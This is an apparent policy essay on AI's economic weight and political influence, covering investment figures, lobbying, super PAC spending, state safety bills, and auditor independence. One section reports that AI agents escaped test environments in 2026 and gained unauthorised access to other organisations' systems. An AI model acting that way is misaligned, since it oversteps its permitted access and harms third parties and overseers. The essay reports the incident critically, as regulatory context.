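American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. The economy as a whole grew at 3.4 percent in the government's first estimate, later revised to 4.3 percent. But estimates of AI's share of growth range from nothing to nearly everything:

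| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, from investment alone | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth |
| St. Louis Federal Reserve economists | Third quarter of 2025 | 39% of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" |
| Federal Reserve Board economists | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| ING, broadest measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50% of growth |
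| ING, after subtracting imports | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 36% of growth |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Investment and imports about equal |
| Apollo | Late 2026 | 1.3 points |

Gizmodo reports the three estimates for 2025, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve Board's. The ING figures are from Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports the Apollo figure, which comes from the investment firm's chief economist.

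Most of the disagreement is about imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 billion on servers, $80 billion of it on imports, investment rises by $100 billion, but GDP rises by only $20 billion because statisticians subtract the imports. Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23 percent of all American imports in 2025. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, rising imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out the rise in computer and software investment.

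The data also have no separate entry for AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the study behind the Federal Reserve Board's figure, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) combined spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, including ordinary office computers. They found the net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter. About a third is a reasonable estimate for early 2026, but the true figure could easily be half that or less.

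The stock market adds to the government's dependence. American households' financial assets have risen from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of every extra dollar, and estimates that the gains add about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44 percent of GDP. This estimate attributes the whole rise to AI, which surely overstates AI's effect. But Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026, economic growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A fall of about 7 percent in share prices between June and December would have been enough to stop that growth in wealth. A government could therefore worry about upsetting AI investors even if every server were imported.

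The military's reliance on AI companies is harder to measure. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and American intelligence agencies have also used the labs' models. Anthropic earns that much in little more than a day, so losing such a contract would hardly hurt it. But the Pentagon has several suppliers and can drop one, as it moved to do with Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over military uses of the company's models. The military would depend much more on a single lab if that lab's model became far better than the rest.

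### Why these figures overstate dependence

A government depends on AI investment only to the extent that the economy would be worse off without it, and some of the money, workers and electricity it uses would otherwise go elsewhere. Rainey notes that data centres displaced home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row up to early 2026. If AI investment fell, some of this investment would probably recover, though not at once.

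The AI industry also lacks the most effective traditional threat, to close a factory and dismiss its workers. American employers blamed AI for 112,713 of the job cuts they announced, 24 percent of the total, according to figures Knightley cites, though some may have used AI as an excuse. An industry that voters associate with layoffs will find it harder to present itself as the source of their jobs.

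A safety rule would not end the boom. If AI adds 0.7 percentage points to growth and a testing requirement reduced that contribution by 2 percent, growth would fall by about 0.014 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Dependence on AI investment is therefore a weak argument against testing models, though it is a strong one against banning data centres.

Politicians may not make this distinction. They see the headline figures, and President Trump responded to the third-quarter numbers by telling reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well". Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs called the idea that AI was driving growth "a very intuitive story", which may have discouraged people from checking it. A government that believes AI is driving growth will be lenient with AI companies even if that belief is wrong.

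Growth in the rest of the economy affects a government's dependence on AI as much as AI's own contribution does. If AI adds 0.7 percentage points to growth and everything else adds 1.4, AI accounts for a third of growth. If everything else added 3.5, AI's share would be a sixth. A government may therefore feel more dependent on AI in a slow-growing economy, where few other industries are doing well. It may also feel dependent in a fast-growing economy if AI adds 8 points and everything else 2, because AI's share would then be 80 percent. Dependence should be lowest when growth is healthy and comes from many industries.

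### Leniency in a boom and in stagnation

The United States was lenient during an AI boom. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to review the previous administration's AI policies and remove those that stood in the way of American leadership. A July order sped up permits for data centres, and a December order targeted state AI laws. The Cato Institute notes that servers and other AI equipment enter the country almost free of tariffs, largely because Trump exempted them in mid-2025 from the tariffs he imposed on most other goods. That exemption is consistent with both structural power and lobbying, and it has nothing to do with safety.

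The EU was lenient while its economy grew slowly. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind in technology and blamed this partly on regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that changes several digital laws and delays part of the AI Act. The delay covers the strict duties that developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to face from August 2026. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed start dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

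The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026, because the Omnibus didn't postpone them. Frontier labs were therefore not the main beneficiaries of the delay, although they gain if more European companies use their models for high-risk tasks. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. As with the Code of Practice, the policy suited the industry but had a plausible justification unrelated to the industry's influence.

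Washington and Brussels both became more lenient despite their different economic growth, which is decent evidence against the simple claim that either booms or stagnation cause leniency. Fear of losing investment could explain both cases, since Washington wanted to keep the investment it had and Brussels wanted to attract investment it lacked. Structural power depends on a government believing it needs the industry, which can happen without a boom.

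However, the comparison can't show the effect of growth in the AI industry or in AI capabilities, because the governments were overseeing the same labs, which were growing at the same speed. The cases aren't independent either, because American officials had pressed the EU to weaken its AI rules. And the American change followed an election, so it might have happened without a boom. A comparison among American states would be more useful. It would be much better evidence of structural power if legislators became less willing to pass AI safety bills after companies announced large data centres in their state, while legislators in similar states without such announcements did not.

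### After AI agents escaped from tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

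The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). In mid-October it demanded documents from both companies, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to the summary of Curi's report in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was pitching its stock-market listing, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

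In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to Constantin, the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

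These inquiries resemble the response to an industrial accident more than the tightening half of a regulatory cycle. In Dagher's cases, governments passed new laws and set up new agencies after a crash had wiped out fortunes, and usually after voters had removed the ruling party. In 2026, AI investment was still growing fast, the same administration was in office, and both inquiries used existing powers.

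The timing is also evidence against a strong version of structural power, because the FTC acted while AI was supporting both American growth and the stock market. Its action makes more sense if leniency depends on how large the risks seem, since an incident can make them seem larger even if the economy stays the same. But the government gives up very little by demanding documents. A better test will be whether either authority imposes a penalty or a restriction that slows a lab down.

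Regulators may lack the legal power to act on the two incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The FTC has to find something unfair or deceptive, and a breach of another company's computers doesn't easily meet that test. After past financial crashes, legislators usually closed gaps like these. If the EU left its research exemption unchanged, that would suggest that governments hadn't really moved from leniency to stricter regulation.

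Fast growth may also weaken the fines. The AI Act caps them at 3 percent of a company's turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was less than $9.3 billion at the end of 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $280 million. At its August 2026 revenue, the company would earn that in less than two days. The cap rises once a new financial year begins, but it would still lag behind the revenue of a company growing sevenfold in eight months. Legislators could fix this by basing the cap on revenue from the latest quarter.

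### If states come to need AI companies more than citizens

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments become much more dependent on AI companies. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals create a separate legal sphere for these companies, which use the advantage to take over other industries, such as energy and logistics. The companies also become partners of the state because their models matter for national security. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be terrible.

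The scenario could happen without fast economic growth, because governments grant the privileges out of a desire for growth. Carvalho thinks the economy could then fail to grow, or even become much smaller. The scenario depends on the leading companies staying well ahead of their competitors. Open-weight models are currently less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a country that lost access to a leading lab could use a slightly older model if it had enough chips.

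Carvalho also argues that elites would have less reason to support public education or welfare if machines did the work, even if no small group of companies stayed ahead. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to work and fight, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have compared the loss of this power to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 in taxes from people and $20 from companies. If AI halved what people earned and taxes on AI companies made up the difference, people would pay $40 and companies $60. A dispute with AI companies would then threaten most of the budget.

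The political influence of pensioners is a reason to doubt this. Most no longer work, and they receive a lot of public money, yet politicians court them because they vote. If elections remain free, people without jobs could be just as influential. But pensioners have always lived among workers whose cooperation the state needed, so nobody knows whether voting rights would survive if hardly anyone had that leverage.

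No country is close to this situation. Soto and colleagues find that AI has had limited effects on the American job market so far, and that the evidence points to a phase of building without broad displacement of workers. Carvalho's scenario is a forecast about AI that can replace most human labour, and the investment figures for 2026 can neither confirm it nor rule it out. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would be a better early sign, because it would fall as governments relied less on workers.

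## How political money works, and when public attention defeats it

Politicians need votes as well as investment, which gives AI companies and their investors another way to influence them. In 2026 these companies and investors hired more lobbyists and spent tens of millions of dollars on the American midterm elections. The elections went badly for those who wanted lighter rules, and voters turned against data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them. But frontier labs care most about detailed rules on testing and reporting, which very few voters follow.

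### Lobbying by the AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

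Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than AI labs, but their spending isn't necessarily growing. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), compared with $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, summarising the Financial Times). Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

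These sources don't all count the same payments. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, add up to $4.4 million. Comparing figures from the same group is therefore safer than comparing figures from different groups.

The labs spend a tiny share of their revenue on lobbying. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million in the second quarter, about 16 minutes of revenue at its August 2026 rate. Its lobbying spending has grown much more slowly than its revenue, which rose more than sevenfold in the first eight months of the year. Peltzman's prediction that regulators are stricter in a boom holds only if an industry's influence grows more slowly than its profits. The lobbying figures are weak evidence of this, because spending is a poor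 measure of influence. They more strongly suggest that the labs could spend far more if they thought it would help.

### How super PACs reward and deter legislators

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections, as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It spends most of its money on advertisements for or against a candidate.

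The crypto industry, though fairly small, spent heavily on the 2024 elections through its super PAC, Fairshake. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Congressman Jamaal Bowman, all of whom lost. The industry's super PACs avoided mentioning crypto in their advertisements in the most important races (Fortune, 2024). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million and credits it with a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. That overstates the money's effect, since the same election also produced a president and a Congress who were friendlier to crypto.

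Suppose an industry has $100 million and 50 legislators are considering sponsoring a strict bill. Spending $2 million against each of them might not defeat anyone. If the industry instead spends $10 million to defeat one, and the other 49 believe they could be next, it influences all 50 and still has $90 million. The threat works best when no legislator tests it, so a super PAC that spends little may be very influential or not influential at all. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the super PACs' strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

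Rewards are cheaper. A super PAC can spend modest sums on candidates who are almost certain to win and hope that they remember the help. Backing likely winners also improves its record. Fairshake's spokesman announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Picking the favourites in those 74 races without spending anything would have produced about the same record.

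### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. It has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The group supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws, and said at its launch that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, according to Fortune (2025).

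Public First began a few months later to counter it, and also has an arm for each party. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, although its co-leader Brad Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could replace those laws. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The company bars the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, but a group that receives money for public education can use more of its other donations for politics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network's super PACs, which can spend it on elections.

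The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC notes that both support some safety rules and want to protect children online. Neither is fully open about its donors. Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors, but the network also has a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, according to Citation Needed. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that this is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent.

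### The Bores race

The networks fought each other hardest in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Several super PACs that favor AI regulation spent about $19 million supporting him. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million.

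Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future can't take much credit for the result, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. He supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not, so the industry may have ended up with a congressman it likes less. Dean Ball, then about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

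The race probably also weakened the network's threat. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale (Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for AI safety. Kovacevich replied that people only need to spin when they fail. Both have a point. Public First spent a lot on a candidate who lost, but it also showed other legislators that someone might pay to defend them.

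### Whether a divided industry protects the public

The industry spent $27 million fighting itself over one seat, so it is not a single coalition in Olson's sense. The split helped the public in one way, because a legislator who wants strict rules can now expect money from one part of the industry if another part attacks. The rivalry may also have changed what companies ask for. By June, OpenAI had begun to support stronger state safety rules and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Carson claims that pressure from his side led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future, though he has an interest in saying so.

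But this protection depends on what the donors want. If Anthropic decided that regulation had gone far enough, the legislator would lose a defender. Neither network has a reason to spend money on issues where the labs agree. If both labs wanted low fines and disagreed only about whether to publish safety plans, voters would see an expensive fight about publication, and the fines would stay low whoever won. On balance, the split between the labs makes it harder for the industry to block all regulation but does much less to ensure that the rules are good.

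A third group of donors has less in common with the labs. Two super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, are funded by teachers' unions, Democratic donors and technology workers, and try to embarrass candidates who take money from the AI industry. They can oppose the labs on issues where neither larger network takes a position, although teachers and technology workers also have jobs to protect. All 11 candidates they targeted in the November elections lost, by Gage's count. But most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many would have lost anyway.

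### The midterm results

Both networks had strong records by early July. Of Leading the Future's 28 candidates, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Most of these candidates would probably have won anyway, because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, according to Kovacevich.

The networks then largely avoided the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Alternatively, the networks may have favoured safe seats because they wanted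 to reward friends, and Leading the Future did keep more than $20 million for later.

Leading the Future lost the few competitive races it entered. It spent the largest amount, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

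Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who cared. Carson said, "We showed our might." Public First also called the results a crushing blow to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, an odd description because the network has a lot of money from Anthropic, itself an AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

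The results are weak evidence about money because the national swing to the Democrats affected nearly every race. Piper argued in June that Fairshake's method had worked because most voters ignore crypto, and that it would fail for AI because Americans were starting to care about it intensely. Yet crypto super PACs also lost most of the important general-election races they spent money on in 2026, including the one in which they spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown had made data centres a central issue of his campaign, so public anger about AI may have hurt crypto's candidate too. But the national swing against Republicans is a simpler explanation for the losses.

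### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI's political money range from about $44 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $44 million | Spending by the two networks to the end of June 2026 | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two networks on primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs to 6 November | Gage |
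| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs over the whole cycle | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Donations from AI companies and their leaders and investors | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs together | White |

The donations figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It is much larger than the spending figures because it includes money that groups had not yet spent on candidates, and gifts to nonprofits that may never spend it on candidates. Without about $170 million from crypto, White's total is close to the $79 million that Stan reports for AI. The $72.3 million and $79 million figures probably differ because they come from trackers with different lists of relevant super PACs. All of these figures leave out lobbying, and the spending totals cover only federal elections. Meta alone has set aside $65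 million to elect state officials who are friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

Of the $72.3 million, groups that Gage's source classifies as favoring safety spent $44.4 million, and those it classifies as favoring innovation spent $27.9 million. This spending by super PACs in federal elections contradicts what the head of one AI safety group told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

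### Votes on data centres

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026, and went against the industry in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned all data centres, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). All seven measures in Illinois went against the industry, although some were only advisory. A community in Wisconsin decided to require voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million.

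This is much better evidence of public opinion than the congressional races, because people voted on the question itself and donors could not help elect a friendlier candidate instead. The 41 places weren't typical, since a town is more likely to hold such a vote if residents are already angry. But the opposition goes well beyond them. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the election, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

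The votes are weak evidence of what people think about safety rules for AI models. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land, which people could also have about a warehouse or a steel plant. A town can ban data centres without affecting how a lab tests its models, because the lab can train them somewhere else.

### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation for why business wins some political fights and loses others. Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. These rules decide who controls large companies, but they are technical and most voters never think about them. He found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was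 in government.

Culpepper explained this by salience, meaning how much ordinary voters care about an issue compared with others. When salience is low, politicians gain few votes by learning the details, so they defer to managers' expertise. Journalists have little reason to investigate, and officials often leave the drafting to small working groups in which business is well represented. When salience rises, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and parties begin to compete over the issue. His contrasting case was executive pay, which angers voters and which managers found much harder to keep out of party politics.

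A bill can get months of coverage in the technology press and still have low salience if most voters have never heard of it. The theory doesn't predict that business always loses when the public is paying attention. Attention would help the labs if most voters liked them and wanted fewer rules.

Super PACs seem to understand the advantage of keeping public attention off their issues. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto groups ran advertisements that mostly attacked President Trump and only occasionally mentioned their own industries, according to Fortune (2026). By running an advertisement about immigration or health care, a super PAC can punish a legislator for an AI bill without alerting voters to the bill, and the legislator will still know why the advertisement ran.

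### Three state bills, from draft to final text

California and New York have produced the most important American safety bills for frontier AI. All three became weaker before they reached their final form:

| Bill | Earlier version | Final version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | New state agency for frontier models; penalties for unsafe practices before any harm | No new agency; penalties mainly after harm or an imminent threat | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
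| California SB 53 | Outside audits from 2030 | No required audits | Governor signed it, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | No such ban; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Governor signed it, December 2025 |

SB 1047 is a difficult case for Culpepper's theory. It was the most fiercely debated of the three bills, with OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress against it and Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors for it, yet its opponents won. After Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener removed the proposed new agency and narrowed the penalties, and Anthropic then tentatively supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. The theory can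 explain this if few voters were following the debate, which is likely, since AI ranked low among voters' concerns even two years later. But the theory would be hard to disprove if it counted even a dispute between Musk and OpenAI as quiet.

SB 53 is much less demanding, requiring disclosure but no particular safeguard. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended transparency. SB 53 could be evidence that the companies had made anything stronger impossible, or that the state had found a more sensible first step. Dropping the audits favored the labs in either case.

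The RAISE Act fits the theory best. New York's legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025, and in the following months Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with the bill's sponsors as a condition of signing it. According to CNBC, the changes weakened the reporting requirements and reduced the penalties, bringing the law closer to California's. Such negotiations take place in private, after most of the public debate is over. Leading the Future later supported the final law while spending $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

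The RAISE Act does not quite pass Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The policy moved in the direction the industry had lobbied for. But Hochul also had a reasonable argument that companies should face similar rules in both states, and nobody outside the negotiations knows how much that argument mattered.

Fast growth weakens these fines more than it weakens the EU's, which rise with a company's turnover. At its August 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in $1 million, the fine in the final law, in about eight minutes, and $30 million, the fine in the earlier version, in about four hours. Neither fine would deter it much, although a public penalty could hurt its reputation.

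### Whether fast growth keeps voters interested

Americans began to pay more attention to AI in 2026. In a Blue Rose Research survey of 39 issues, AI had risen in importance more than any other, but by June it still ranked 29th. In November, 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a person can call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it and still care more about 28 other issues. Attention probably also rose in the five months between the polls.

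As the AI industry grows, it becomes more visible because it builds data centres in more towns, and many people blame those for higher power bills. Growth in AI capabilities threatens jobs and can lead to accidents like the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. By contrast, growth of the whole economy may leave people with fewer complaints if their incomes rise. In 2026 the industry and its models' capabilities were growing much faster than most people's incomes, which may be the worst combination for the labs. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes voters who felt that the industries driving growth had made their lives worse.

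Public attention also fades, and the speed of AI progress affects how often new events revive it. If interest halves every six months after an accident, it will fall below 1 percent of its peak when accidents are four years apart, but never below half when they are six months apart. Fast progress could keep the public interested in AI politics for years, although people may get used to accidents that don't affect them personally.

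Even a constantly attentive public may overlook the rules that matter most to the labs. A politician can please angry voters by supporting a moratorium on data centres, and those voters can easily see whether any are being built. Voters can't check whether an agency has defined a "serious incident" so narrowly that a lab never has to report one. A single law may lead to dozens of such definitions, and the companies' lobbyists work on them every quarter, while members of Congress face voters at most every two years.

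Public attention can still help indirectly. If officials expect the next accident to make the front page, they may refuse a convenient definition that they would have to defend afterwards. Frequent accidents are therefore more useful than a single election for keeping a regulator honest, but relying on them is a terrible way to do it. It also works only if someone outside the lab learns of the accidents.

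## Who should pay and choose the evaluators of AI models

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a lab's models or audit its safety practices. They could tell regulators and the public about accidents that a lab would rather keep quiet, but an evaluator hired by a lab usually wants to be hired again. Suppose it earns $2 million for each review, and a critical report lowers its chance of getting the next job from 90 percent to 40 percent. That report costs it $1 million in future income on average, even if nobody at the lab has asked it to leave anything out.

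Companies in many industries choose and pay their own examiners. The best evidence on how much this matters and what can be done about it comes from factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

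Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly picked about half of them for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool, not from the plant.
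3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants that still hired their own auditors. These checks made it possible to compare the auditors' reports directly with the plants' actual pollution.

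| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, by repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

*Source: Duflo and colleagues. "Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.*

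Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59 percent of repeat checks found levels above it. Auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although the auditors' numbers still clustered suspiciously below the limit.

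Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants with assigned auditors also became cleaner, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because an honest report was more likely to hurt a plant if its pollution was far above the limit. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off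 its power over 70 percent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

A truthful evaluation of a frontier AI model will have less effect if it goes to an agency that can't punish anyone, such as America's CAISI, than if it goes to the European Commission, which can impose fines.

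### Why no single part can take the credit

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant in the reformed group got all four, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Knowing which changes mattered would be useful, since random assignment is politically harder to adopt than higher pay.

The four parts also depend on one another, so the credit can't be split between them. An auditor who gets more money but faces no checks can keep the money and file the same false report. Repeat checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the samples.

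The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest of the reform, so there is some evidence about its effect alone. Pollution readings in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus started, and nothing similar happened in the comparison group. Duflo and colleagues think the bonus had its own effect, but its timing wasn't random, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

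The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They followed it for only two years and note that the colleges making the repeat checks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers kept promoting the findings to Indian agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

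### Credit ratings, where the borrower still pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and banks and pension funds rely on their grades. Since the 1970s the big agencies have mostly charged the borrowers they grade. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08 they gave their top grade to a huge number of securities built from risky mortgages, and later downgraded many to junk.

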